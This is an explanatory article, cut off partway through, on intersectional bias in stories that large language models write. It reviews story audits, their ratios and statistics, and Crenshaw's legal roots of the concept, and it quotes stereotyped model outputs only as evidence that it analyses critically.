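# Intersectional bias in open-ended text from large language models, and its link to training corpora

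## What intersectional bias and open-ended prompting are

Large language models write text in response to prompts, and people use them for stories, practice dialogues and descriptions of invented people, among much else. Such prompts are open-ended when they leave many details to the model. Someone who asks for a story about a doctor, for example, usually does not specify the doctor's name, gender, race or background, so the model fills these in. Intersectional bias in open-ended text is a skew in these details that is tied to a combination of identities, such as Latina students or Asian women at work, and that cannot be inferred from how the model treats each identity separately. A common explanation is that models learn such skews from their training text, but this is a separate claim from the claim that the skews exist.

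*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) includes a story written by Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic. The researchers asked for a story of at most 100 words about an American star student who mentors a struggling student in foreign language class. In the story, John is the star of his Spanish class. He notices that Maria, who recently moved from Mexico, is having trouble. Spanish is her native language, but she finds it hard to read and write. John tutors her before and after school, and by the end of the semester she excels.

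The request specified two students, their roles, the type of class, the word "American" and the length. The model made the mentor male and the struggling student female, and gave her a Spanish name and a home abroad. It also chose Spanish as the language being taught, which is odd because a Mexican student would probably already speak it. The story doesn't mention where John, the mentor, is from. Linguists call this asymmetry markedness, meaning that some identities are mentioned explicitly while others are treated as the default and left unstated.

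A single story is weak evidence of bias. Many real students speak a language at home but cannot write it well, and a human author might have come up with the same plot. The story becomes stronger evidence if the same prompt, repeated many times, produces a Maria who tutors a John much less often than a John who tutors a Maria. How often each version appears depends on how the model generates text.

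### How a model comes to write a story

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over a training corpus, a huge body of text mostly from the web, and adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Developers choose what goes into the corpus and can give some sources more weight than others. *We Don’t Talk About That* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 2, its 2023 model, on 2 trillion tokens and gave extra weight to the sources it considered most factual.

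Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training uses example answers and feedback to turn it into an assistant. For Llama 2, Meta rewarded the model for producing the kinds of text people preferred, then trained it further on texts generated from prompts about safety. People's preferences about what makes a nice story could easily influence the model during post-training.

The last step is sampling. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a random draw picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. In effect, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the star student's name is John with probability 60%, Emily with 30% and Maria with 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged.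 At 0.5, the setting that Devinney and colleagues used, the sampler squares each probability and rescales, which gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. Maria drops from one story in ten to roughly one in fifty, even though the model and its corpus are the same. At a temperature of 0, the sampler always picks the most likely name, which is John.

Because each output is drawn at random, a bias shows up only over many runs. If a model makes the star student a Latina in 10% of its stories, a batch of ten stories has about a one-in-three chance of containing none. A thousand stories are enough to estimate the rate to within about two percentage points. Rare combinations need more stories, since one that occurs in one story out of 200 will be missing from a batch of 100 about six times in ten. Shieh and colleagues accordingly ran each of their 100 prompts 1,000 times on each of five models. A thousand runs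 of one prompt give a precise result only for that prompt, and a different wording may change the result, so a careful audit also varies the scenario.

### Crenshaw and the General Motors case

The idea that combinations of traits such as race and sex need their own analysis comes from law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) examined how courts had handled employment suits by Black women. In one case, *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women sued the carmaker over its seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job when the company laid people off by seniority during a recession. The plaintiffs argued that the system perpetuated the company's past discrimination.

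The court considered the sex and race claims separately. It found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race suit against the company, which they resisted because theirs was not purely a race claim. The court wrote that they could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It worried that protected classes could multiply by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

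Crenshaw argued that this approach defines sex discrimination by white women's experience and race discrimination by Black men's, so the law protects a Black woman only where her experience matches one or the other. She called this a single-axis framework, and wrote that the intersectional experience "is greater than the sum of racism and sexism". She also noted that she knew of no court that had rejected a white man's reverse-discrimination suit for combining race and sex, although "white man" also combines the two. White men counted as the norm, much as John does in the story.

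In *Moore v Hughes Helicopter*, another case in her article, the court let the plaintiff use only statistics about Black women. The company employed so few Black women that she could hardly have shown a disparity even if one existed. Auditors of language models have the same problem, because every identity they add to a combination leaves fewer characters in each group.

### When two gaps add up and when they do not

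Crenshaw's remark about a sum can be read arithmetically. Suppose two models write many stories about a star student and a struggling one, and we calculate the share of each group's characters who get the struggling role. All the figures are invented.

| Group | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 20% | 20% |
| White women | 30% | 30% |
| Latino men | 40% | 40% |
| Latina women | 50% | 75% |

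In Model A, being a woman adds 10 points and being Latino adds 20, whatever the other trait. Start from the white men's 20%, add both gaps, and the result is 50%, exactly the rate for Latinas. The effects are additive. In Model B the same sum again predicts 50%, but the rate is 75%. The remaining 25 points are the interaction, the part that belongs to the combination:

interaction = Latinas − Latino men − white women + white men = 75 − 40 − 30 + 20 = 25

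Health researchers use the same calculation with different terms. *Intersectional equity in health care*, a study of gender and education in northern Sweden, calls the gap between the doubly disadvantaged and doubly advantaged groups the joint disparity (55 points in Model B). It calls the gap for each disadvantage alone a referent disparity (10 and 20 points). Subtracting both referent disparities from the joint disparity gives the excess intersectional disparity.

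A combined group can fare worse than each single-trait group even when the traits don't interact, so this comparison alone can't establish intersectional bias. Latinas, for instance, fare worse than white women and Latino men in both models. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) object to the comparison as a test in *LLM GerryMandering*. In their example, a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression, compared with a Hindu man. A Muslim woman who gets only these two shifts is 5 points from him, by Pythagoras, which is farther than either shift alone. The test would count this as intersectional bias, although the two traits have not interacted.

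Single-trait figures can also hide an interaction completely. Suppose the rates are 40% for white men, 20% for white women, 20% for Latino men and 40% for Latinas, with equally many characters in each group. Women and men then both average 30%, as do white and Latino characters, so separate audits of gender and race would find no disparity.

The additive test also has a weakness, because its result depends on the scale. In Model A, the white women's rate is 1.5 times the white men's, and the Latino men's is twice the white men's. Multiplying the white men's rate by both ratios predicts 60% for Latinas, so on this scale their actual rate of 50% looks like an interaction in their favour. Model B's 75% exceeds both the additive and the multiplicative predictions. Rahul and colleagues call their additive criterion "a working definition rather than the theory's own", which seems suitably cautious.

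The theory itself is broader and less settled. The philosophers Gasdaglis and Madva note that scholars have read intersectionality as a thesis about social kinds, oppression, experience, the limits of the law and statistical method. *Understanding unequal ageing* treats it as a framework for understanding differences and social power, which a missing interaction term cannot refute. Model A is still harmful, and Latinas fare worst under it. The stricter sense of "intersectional bias" is worth keeping because the two patterns call for different explanations. A gender skew and a race skew with separate sources would be enough to produce Model A, while Model B requires a cause specific to Latinas.

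### Three kinds of prompt

An open-ended prompt leaves the content of the answer up to the model. An identity-free prompt is an open-ended prompt that names no race, gender or sexual orientation, like the one that produced John and Maria, although that prompt did contain the word "American". Researchers use such prompts to see whom a model puts into a story by default, and in which role. But they must infer identity from names and pronouns, which are imperfect clues, and choose a baseline distribution to compare the output with. For example, whether Latinas appear too rarely depends on whether the baseline is the population, a workforce, the training corpus or equal shares.

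An identity-stated prompt names or signals the identity of the person to be described. Devinney and colleagues use one template for prompts with and without a stated identity, asking for a story about "someone" or, for example, "a Muslim woman" going shopping. In *Marked Personas* (2023), Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky ask models to describe an imagined person from a stated group, and look for what distinguishes descriptions of marked groups from those of the unmarked default. Naming a group guarantees enough text about it, even if models would rarely mention it unprompted, but also means the method cannot show how often they would. In mixed designs, the prompt states one trait and the model invents the others.

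Fill-in-the-blank benchmarks are older and more constrained than open-ended prompts. The researcher writes a sentence such as "The Black woman works as a ..." and records which word the model puts next. Scores are easy to compute and compare between models. But a single word can name an occupation without conveying a plot like the one between John and Maria. Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, argue that open-ended tasks are also closer to real use. They cite a 2024 analysis of chatbot conversations by the journalists Jeremy Merrill and Rachel Lerman in which creative writing was the largest category, at 21% of interactions.

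### Representational harm

The harm at issue in John and Maria's story is representational, meaning that it lies in how a text portrays a group or leaves it out, rather than in a decision about a person, such as denying them a job or a loan. Nguyen and colleagues use a taxonomy by Renee Shelby and others that divides such harm into six types: stereotyping a group, demeaning it, erasing it, alienating it, denying people the chance to identify themselves, and treating social categories as fixed essences. A single story can stereotype a group, but erasure usually shows only across thousands of stories, when some kind of person rarely appears. Devinney and colleagues add a harm specific to chatbots, the systematic refusal of harmless prompts, which can make an identity itself look risky.

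Finding an interaction does not show that a pattern harms anyone, because an interaction can be trivial or even flattering, and a purely additive bias can do real damage. Judging harm requires considering the pattern's content and who reads it.

### Why the cause needs its own evidence

Even if thousands of runs confirmed that characters named Maria struggle while those named John excel, the training corpus would be only one possible cause. *Reinforcing intensive motherhood*, a study of gender bias in how models divide up parental duties, lists model specifications, algorithmic constraints, product design and policy decisions as sources of bias alongside the training data. In the case of the tutoring story, the corpus may be full of such scenes. Other possible explanations are that the people who rated answers in post-training liked stories about kindness to newcomers, that a low temperature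 made a mild preference show up in nearly every story, or that the word "American" in the prompt led the model to add a foreigner as a contrast.

All of these would produce the same skewed counts, so counting more stories will not distinguish them. To do that, researchers have to check whether the same combination is skewed in the training text or, better, change that text, retrain the model and see whether the stories change.

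## Story audits that leave identity out of the prompt

The story about John and Maria is one of half a million in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, by Shieh, Vassel and colleagues. They asked five models for very short stories about Americans at school, at work and in their private lives, and counted which characters got which roles. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Claude 2.0 from Anthropic, Llama 2 from Meta and PaLM 2 from Google. The stories were collected between August and November 2023, so the results describe models that the companies have since replaced. The preprint is from 2024, and Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 version in *Nature Communications*. The main ratios are the same in the preprint and the later manuscript, except for one that changed from 83.5 to 83.8.

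### Fifty scenarios in two versions

The researchers wrote 50 scenarios in three domains they call learning, labor and love. Fifteen are set in school classes, fifteen involve occupations from cashier to chief executive, and twenty involve romantic partners, friends or siblings. Each scenario has a power-neutral and a power-laden prompt. In learning, the neutral prompt asks for a story about an American student who excels in a class such as science, and the power-laden one asks for a story about an American star student who mentors a struggling student. In labor, a doctor works an overtime shift in the neutral prompt and treats a patient in need in the power-laden one. In love, two partners go on a date, or one of them pays the bill for the other. With 1,000 runs per prompt on each model, the learning domain alone produced 75,000 neutral and 75,000 power-laden stories.

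The term "power-neutral" is slightly misleading for the learning and labor prompts, because most of them ask for someone successful, such as a student who excels or a teacher who gets tenure. They show whom a model picks as a lone, accomplished American, and it may pick differently for students or teachers in general.

### From a story to a ratio

There were too many stories to read by hand (500,000), so the researchers used GPT-3.5 to extract each character's name and every word that refers to that character. At first, the model found only 80.4% of the gender references and often confused "they" for one person with "they" for a group. The researchers then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 150 stories they had labelled by hand. On a separate set of 4,600 labelled stories, the fine-tuned model found 97.0% of the gender references, and 98.0% of those it returned were correct. It did slightly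 better on names. The researchers used a word list to sort the references into feminine ("she", "sister"), masculine ("he", "husband") and non-binary ("they", "Mx"). An error rate of 2% is harmless to the figures for men and women, but it could distort those for non-binary characters, who make up less than 0.5% of characters in the stories from four of the five models.

Race was harder to infer because about 91% of the responses used first names only. The researchers used Florida's voter registration records, in which 27.4 million people report their own race, to calculate how often people with a given first name belong to each group. In these records, 72.3% of people called Maria are Hispanic or Latino, so the researchers counted each Maria in a story as 0.723 of a Latino character and divided the rest among the other groups. This method, called fractional counting, avoids forcing every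 name into one category, though a first name is still an imperfect sign of race. The Florida records have no Middle Eastern or North African category and combine Pacific Islanders with Asians, so for these two groups the researchers used the countries of origin of people with Wikipedia biographies.

Two ratios summarise the counts. The representation ratio divides a group's share of the characters in neutral stories by its share in a baseline, mostly the US census. A value of 0.5 means that the group appears half as often as its population share would predict. The subordination ratio uses the power-laden stories and needs no outside baseline:

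subordination ratio = group's share of subordinate characters ÷ group's share of dominant characters

A ratio above 1 means that the group appears more often as the one who needs help. Every power-laden story has one character in each role, so dividing the raw counts for a name gives nearly the same result, provided that the models name both characters about equally often. These are the learning stories from all five models combined:

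| Name | Neutral stories | Star student | Struggling student | Struggling ÷ star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37.3 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184.4 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 | undefined |
| Hiroshi | 0 | 0 | 36 | undefined |
| Priya | 0 | 52 | 21 | 0.40 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |

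Maria is the struggling student in 18% of the power-laden stories and the star in 0.5%, while Sarah is the star in 15% and struggles in 8%. This batch of stories is large enough to show that the roles given to John and Maria in that story were not due to chance.

The ratio measures how unevenly a name's characters are split between roles, not how often a reader would encounter the name. Juan's ratio is five times Maria's, but the stories contain six struggling characters named Maria for every one named Juan.

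### Omission

In the neutral stories, between 71.0% (GPT-3.5, learning) and 84.1% (PaLM 2, love) of characters are White by this method. The White share in the 2022 census was 58.9%, so the representation ratios are about 1.2 and 1.4. Every other racial group is underrepresented relative to the census. Their median ratios across the five models range from 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters to 0.66 for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, both in the labor stories.

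Both of those figures can mislead. The baseline for Middle Eastern and North African characters is the group's share of Wikipedia biographies, about 3.8%, which measures worldwide fame and has little to do with who lives in the United States. The 0.66 for Pacific Islanders, the highest ratio for any racial minority, comes from adding up small probabilities for names that mostly belong to other people. Hardly any name in the stories has more than a 24% chance of belonging to a Pacific Islander, so the ratio probably understates how completely the models leave the group out. A keyword search supports this, since "Samoa", "Native Hawaiian" and "Pacific Islander" returned no stories about people from the group.

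Women appear slightly more often than their population share, at a ratio of 1.07. Among students who excel, they outnumber men in the stories from every model except GPT-4. Non-binary characters appear at a tenth of their census share. Couples other than a man and a woman make up less than 3% of the couples in romantic stories. The median ratio for couples of two women is 0.28, or about one couple in 200.

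In a 2025 extended abstract, Shieh and colleagues report underrepresentation of up to a hundredfold, but typical values are much smaller. The median ratios for racial groups correspond to underrepresentation by factors of 1.5 to 4.5, and even the ratio of 0.04 for couples of two non-binary people corresponds to a factor of 25.

### Subordination

The models do not always put women below men. In the learning domain, White women have a median subordination ratio of 0.25, which means they are four times as common among star students as among struggling ones. This pattern holds in all five models. Women in general lead across the school subjects, including math, despite the familiar stereotype. In the work domain, White men have the advantage, with a ratio of 0.69. White men, White women or both were dominant in every combination of model and domain, which was not true of any other racial group.

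Asian characters show how much the domain matters:

| Median subordination ratio | Learning | Labor | Love |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.45 | 3.75 | 2.18 |
| Asian men | 7.70 | 0.86 | 1.46 |

In the stories, Asian women lead in the classroom and are subordinate at work. Asian men show roughly the reverse pattern, although their ratio of 0.86 in labor is too close to 1 to distinguish from no effect. An audit that pooled the two sexes, or the three domains, would miss most of these differences.

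Some of the exceptions come from a single model, PaLM 2, which wrote every story in which Priya or Amari is a star student. In the Florida records, 86.4% of people named Amari identify as Black, and the name has 1,251 star-student roles, far more than any other distinctively Black name. Those roles are evidence of PaLM 2's frequent use of one name more than of how language models portray Black students. Priya's favorable portrayal also doesn't extend to the labor stories, where she is subordinate 490 times and never dominant.

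The same suspicion applies to Maria, since one eccentric model could have produced most of the 13,580 struggling students. The supplementary tables in Shieh and colleagues make it possible to check this for the three domains together. PaLM 2 did write more than half of all subordinate Marias (10,764 of 20,106). But each of the other models also leans the same way:

| Model | Maria subordinate | Maria dominant | Ratio |
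|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 818 | 144 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4 | 414 | 53 | 7.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 2,447 | 144 | 17.0 |
| Llama 2 | 5,663 | 324 | 17.5 |
| PaLM 2 | 10,764 | 1,593 | 6.8 |

This is some of the best evidence in the study. Five models from four companies show a bias in the same direction, with ratios between about 6 and 18, and each ratio has at least 50 dominant Marias in its denominator.

Whether the bias is intersectional in the strict sense, with an interaction between race and gender, is a separate question that the subordination ratio does not answer. The four commonest White and Latino names allow a rough test. Among the characters with each name in the power-laden learning stories, the share who struggle is 36.5% for John, 35.2% for Sarah, 99.5% for Juan and 97.4% for Maria. The interaction is then

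97.4 − 99.5 − 35.2 + 36.5 = −0.8 percentage points,

which is next to nothing. A race gap of over 60 points accounts for nearly all of Maria's disadvantage, and being female adds none. The test has limits, because four names do not stand for four groups and because rates this close to 100% leave an interaction little room to show. Even so, the most quoted example from an audit of intersectional bias looks mostly like bias against Latino names.

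Asian students are a better candidate for an interaction between race and gender. The median ratio for Asian men in learning is 17 times that for Asian women, whereas the ratios for John and Sarah hardly differ. The comparison is rough because it sets group medians against two individual names, but an interaction would produce this kind of difference in gender gaps.

### Where the ratios above 1,000 come from

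The group ratios for Asian characters in the table are in the single digits. The claim in the study's abstract that models are "hundreds to thousands of times more likely" to omit or subordinate minority characters is based on a third measure.

Fractional counting dilutes the ratios for minority groups. Sarah is 83.1% White in the name data, so the 10,925 star students called Sarah add the equivalent of up to 1,850 characters to other groups, far more than the 364 starring Marias add in total. A group's ordinary subordination ratio therefore depends heavily on characters most readers would assume are White.

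To get around this, the researchers calculated a median racialized subordination ratio. They took the characters of one gender and kept only those whose names had more than a given probability of belonging to a group, for example 50% Latino. Raising this threshold removes names like Sarah and leaves names like Maria. They calculated the subordination ratio for the remaining characters at every threshold from 1% to 100%, then took the median. This avoids choosing a single, arbitrary cut-off.

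By this measure, minority characters are more often subordinate in 104 of the 120 combinations of race, gender, model and domain, while White characters are in only one of 30. Some values are very large, including 1,308.6 for Latino boys in Claude 2.0's learning stories, 352.2 for Asian women in its labor stories, and 350.7 for Middle Eastern and North African men in PaLM 2's labor stories.

A ratio this large needs a denominator close to zero. In the 2025 extended abstract's example, Claude made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once. (The supplementary tables list the same two counts for all three domains together, so some of the 1,380 may be friends or employees instead of students.) If Claude had written one more story with a dominant Juan, the ratio would have fallen from 1,380 to 690. If it had written one fewer, the ratio would be undefined, as it is for Ahmed,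 and the result would depend on how the researchers replaced the zero.

The uncertainty is easy to estimate. For two counts *a* and *b*, the logarithm of their ratio has a standard error of roughly √(1/*a* + 1/*b*), and the smaller count dominates. This gives the following 95% ranges:

| Name and stories | Counts | Ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, learning, all models | 13,580 to 364 | 37 | 34 to 41 |
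| Juan, learning, all models | 2,213 to 12 | 184 | 105 to 325 |
| Juan, all domains, Claude 2.0 | 1,380 to 1 | 1,380 | 190 to 9,800 |

The approximation is poor when one count is 1, but it is good enough to show that a claim of "thousands of times" has almost no precision.

The finding holds when we pool more names. Characters with Claude's seven most common Latino male names (Juan, Diego, Luis, Jose, Carlos, Miguel and Marco) are subordinate 3,222 times and dominant 12 times across the three domains, a ratio of about 270. This means 99.6% of them are in the subordinate role, when an even split would be 50%. That percentage is less striking than the 1,380 figure but much more stable, because one extra story barely changes it.

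### Stereotypes in the plots

Counting roles cannot show why a character struggles, so the team read stories with the most common names and defined three stereotypes. The perpetual foreigner is a minority character portrayed as an outsider in the United States. The white savior is a well-meaning White person who rescues people seemingly unable to help themselves. The noble savage is an Indigenous person portrayed as simple, pure and rooted in the past. Two of the researchers then coded 24 stories, three for each identity category. They initially agreed on 75% of the stories and reached consensus after allowing a story to contain more than one stereotype.

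In a GPT-4 story, Ahmed is a "cantankerous" student from Cairo who struggles with English and engineering until Charlie tutors him. In a PaLM 2 story, a software developer named John teaches Priya, his new Indian employee, about American work culture, and she is grateful. In a Claude story, Jamal loses his job and cannot feed his children. Sara, a social worker, arranges food and a payment plan for him and tells him that helping people is her calling.

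The prompts dictate much of this. A request for a story about a social worker helping a client in need already specifies a needy client and a helpful social worker. The models added the names Jamal for the client and Sara for the social worker, and they made Ahmed cantankerous and had him come from Cairo. The coding also goes beyond the text in places. The researchers describe Jamal as a single father, but the story only calls him a father of three. In the preprint, Shieh and colleagues gave "slow" as an example of words suggesting that Maria lacks intelligence, but the story they print uses only "slowly", to describe how she gains confidence. The later manuscript drops the example.

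The researchers searched the stories for keywords to find identities that cannot be inferred from names. Few stories matched, but those that did were very similar. "Inuit" matched 13 stories, 12 of which featured a sick patient. "Native American" matched 109, of which 68 treated Native Americans as a topic in history or another class. In 18 of the 19 stories with a dominant Native American character, that character taught a traditional hobby such as making dreamcatchers. "Transgender" matched three of the 500,000 stories, all about someone who became homeless after coming out.

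In 14,282 stories about a man and a woman with unequal finances, the man had the financial advantage in 66.4%. In all 32 financial stories with a non-binary character called Alex, Alex depended on a partner. That result would be unlikely to occur by chance if the true rate were near two-thirds, but it covers only one name.

### The claim of psychological harm

The preprint describes the stereotypes in the stories as "known to trigger psychological harms", in particular stereotype threat, the idea that reminding people of a negative stereotype about their group makes them perform worse, for instance on a test. The later manuscript is more careful and refers mostly to potential harm. No readers took part in the study, and Shieh and colleagues acknowledge in the later manuscript that they did not directly examine people's exposure to the outputs.

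The argument relies on an analogy with earlier experiments. In one, women studying math, science or engineering watched a video about their field. They felt less of a sense of belonging if the video showed a gender imbalance, while men's reactions did not depend on it. In another, Asian American women did better or worse on a test depending on whether a questionnaire beforehand drew attention to their race or their gender. The manuscript compares the names in the stories with the word lists that psychologists have used to evoke stereotypes. The match is loose, because the list for race includes the surnames Chang and Wong but consists mostly of words like "wok", "kimono" and "Chinatown". A hundred-word story in which Priya thanks her mentor is a rather different stimulus, and its effect on readers would need to be tested.

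The evidence for the original effect is also weaker than the preprint implies. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts ran an experiment on gender and mathematics with 2,064 Dutch secondary-school students and published it in 2018 as a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers have any results. They found no overall effect of stereotype threat on the girls' scores. A null result for one stereotype in one country doesn't show that stereotype threat never occurs, and it isn't direct evidence about race. But the preprint's claim that stereotype threat "explains persistent performance gaps" between groups is too strong. There is also no direct evidence that the stories impair readers' thinking, though they may hurt some readers, and a portrayal can be demeaning whether or not it lowers anyone's test score.

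### Nationality in the same stories

Nguyen and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, went back to the 500,000 stories to see which characters the models explicitly connect to another country, as in "Maria, an American cook of Mexican heritage".

Searching for country names can misidentify a character's nationality, because "Mexican" may describe a restaurant and "Jordan" may be a basketball player. When the researchers relied on string matching, only 59% of the nationalities they attributed to the second character were correct. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini on 200 examples to identify who each term describes, which raised the figure to 98% on 611 hand-labelled examples.

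Of the 500,000 stories, 26,774 mention a country other than the United States, and in 9,710 of those the term describes a character. Nguyen and colleagues count 210 of these stories as neutral and 9,050 as power-laden, which leaves 450 unaccounted for. In the power-laden stories, the foreign or foreign-descended character is subordinate in 8,919 and dominant in 145, a ratio of 61.5. Both counts are large enough for that ratio to be fairly precise.

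Italy accounts for 42% of the foreign references among the dominant characters, and in all but two of those stories the character teaches someone to cook Italian food. No dominant character has a link to any African country. The most common countries among subordinate characters are Mexico (18.4%), France (12.4%) and India (12.2%).

France's high place suggests that being foreign is not a single stereotype, and the next analysis explores this. For each country with more than 15 characters, Nguyen and colleagues calculated how its characters were distributed over the 150 possible roles (50 neutral, 50 dominant and 50 subordinate), then grouped countries with similar distributions. They measured each group's variety by its entropy, which is low when a few roles account for most of the characters. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an equivalent number of equally common roles, out of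 a maximum of 150:

| Countries | Commonest role | Share in that role | Equivalent number of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee mentored by a software developer | 59.3% | 7 |
| Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya, Nigeria and four others | Patient treated by a doctor | 57.5% | 7 |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | Patient treated by a nurse | 50.5% | 8 |
| France, Italy, Japan, Brazil and ten others | Friend who learns a life skill | 19.5% | 19 |
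| Mexico, China, South Korea and four others | Struggling student in foreign language class | 17.7% | 25 |

French characters are usually someone's friend or partner, and Kenyan characters are usually patients. The grouping used only these roles, yet it put together four countries where, as the researchers observe, the United States has had a major military presence in the past 75 years. Some countries contribute very few stories, however. Iran has 16 characters, and Guatemala has 144, the most in its group.

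All these numbers are small compared with the half million stories. The 210 neutral stories that portray immigrants are 0.08% of all 250,000 neutral stories. Nguyen and colleagues report 1.8% because they divide by only the 11,830 neutral stories that mention another country, and they contrast this with the 14.3% of the US population born abroad. Neither percentage can be compared well with a population share, because a hundred-word story about an immigrant may not mention where the person was born.

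The John and Maria story, in which she has just moved from Mexico, casts her as a perpetual foreigner, but it is less typical than its prominence suggests. Mexico accounts for about 1,640 subordinate characters. Even if all of them were called Maria, more than nine in ten of the 20,106 subordinate Marias would have no stated connection to Mexico. Some of these Marias may be foreign in ways the method misses, such as a city of origin or trouble with English.

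### Does the word "American" explain it?

The prompts describe the dominant character as American and leave the other character's nationality unspecified. Foreign characters may therefore appear in subordinate roles for reasons other than bias. A model may favour whatever country the prompt mentions, a form of sycophancy, or it may treat "American" as a contrast and make the second character foreign. If so, the same pattern should appear with other countries, so a star student described as Iranian should tutor non-Iranians.

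Nguyen and colleagues tested this by rewriting the 50 power-laden prompts for 195 countries, asking for "a star student from Iran" or "a software developer from Canada". GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote 30 stories for each prompt and country, 292,500 in all. Only 172 contained a character from a country other than the one in the prompt, and that character was subordinate every time.

The United States accounted for 21 of the 172 stories, followed by the Netherlands with six. The model wrote 1,500 stories for each country, so the rate was 1.4% for the United States and about 0.05% for the other 194 countries together, an average of less than one such story per country. The comparison uses the same model and prompt wording throughout, and a 27-fold difference is too large to be due to chance, even with only 21 stories. Something about the United States in particular makes the model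 invent a needy foreigner, since naming a country does not generally have that effect.

The researchers also argue that changing the model made little difference, but they used the wrong denominator for the older models. They compare 1.4% for GPT-4.1 Nano with 1.8% for the older models, which they calculated by dividing 8,919 stories by all 500,000. Half of those 500,000 stories were neutral and had no subordinate role to fill. Dividing by the 250,000 power-laden stories gives 3.6%, more than twice the new rate. The new model, or the change from "American" to "from the United States", apparently did reduce the number of subordinate foreigners.

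Stories that put other countries in the dominant role still differed by country. The researchers compared phrases in stories about the Global Majority, which they define as the member countries of the Group of 77, a United Nations bloc of mostly developing countries, with phrases in stories about the rest. "Mango tree", "bustling market" and "eyes sparkling" were distinctive of the first group, and "final exam", "semester end" and "clear explanations" of the second. In one story, an insurance agent works in Kabul's marketplace, where "insurance was a foreign concept to many". The agent is the dominant character, but the setting is still stereotyped. Mango trees do grow in many of these countries, so the phrase list alone cannot distinguish stereotypes from realistic local detail.

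The test weakens the sycophancy explanation but only partly answers the objection, because every prompt in both studies gave the dominant character a country. Neither study included a prompt in which a star student of no stated nationality mentors a struggling student, which would show directly how much the word "American" contributes to the American results. The second study also did not count names. It shows that subordinate foreigners are rare when a story's hero comes from Iran or Canada, but not whether the 13,580 struggling characters named Maria would still appear if the prompt didn't say that the star was American.

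## Audits that fix one trait and let the model invent the rest

Shieh and colleagues had to infer race from first names because their prompts did not ask for it. Other audits give the model one fact about a person, such as a job, a religion or an income level, and ask for a story or profile that includes demographic details. The researchers then record which details the model added and check which ones tend to appear together. This method also works for traits that can't be inferred from a name, such as education or immigration status.

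Asking a model to specify demographics may also change what else it writes. A model that must give every character an ethnicity can't omit it the way Claude did with John, and it may respond as if the user wanted variety.

### The design of StereoTales

The largest of these audits, *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), tested 23 models from 10 providers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It comes from Giskard, a company that sells testing for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in finding faults in them. Giskard has published the code and data, so others can check the results. The study covers 19 attributes, such as age, religion, income and housing, with 79 possible values in total, and 36 scenarios that range from a family dinner to robbing a grocery store. Pairing every value with every scenario gives 2,844 prompts. Native speakers translated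 them into ten languages, and each model answered each prompt once in each language, for a total of 654,120 stories.

A prompt might ask for a story of about 200 words in which a Muslim character takes a blood test, with "many details" about the character's background, such as ethnicity, education, politics and immigration status. Three small language models then read each story and fill in the character's profile. They vote on each attribute, and record it as unknown if they disagree or the story gives no evidence. The researchers checked 30 English and French stories by hand, but none in the other eight languages. The automatic profiles agreed with the researchers on 86.5% of the attributes, contradicted them on 4.8%, and left the rest unknown. For immigration status and professional field, the contradiction rate was 13%, or four stories out of 30.

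### From a table of counts to a lift

For each model and each pair of attributes, the researchers build a table. The rows are the values that the prompt fixed, such as the three genders, and the columns are the values that the model chose, such as eleven professional fields. The first step tests whether the rows make any difference. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a table at least this uneven if they made none. A large table can pass such a test with a trivial difference, so the researchers also require a minimum value of Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one:

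*V* = √(χ² ÷ (*n* × *d*))

Here χ² measures how far the counts are from those expected if the attributes were independent, *n* is the number of stories, and *d* is one less than the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The researchers use a version of *V* corrected for small samples and require it to be at least 0.3/√*d*. For gender and professional field, *d* is 2, so the minimum is about 0.21.

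The second step looks for the individual cells responsible. A cell counts as an association if it passes its own Fisher test and has a lift of at least 2:

lift(*a*, *b*) = P(*b* given *a*) ÷ P(*b*)

Each model writes 3,960 stories in which the prompt fixes the character's field of work (eleven fields, 36 scenarios and ten languages), and 360 of these are about characters in business, finance or law. Le Jeune and colleagues list a lift of 8.8 for the association between this field and Jewish characters. For example, with invented counts, if 45 of the 3,960 characters are Jewish and 36 of those 45 work in this field, then Jewish characters make up 10% of characters in the field (36/360) and 1.14% of characters overall (45/3,960). Dividing 10 by 1.14 gives a lift of 8.8. A lift this high can occur even when 90% of the characters in the field are not Jewish.

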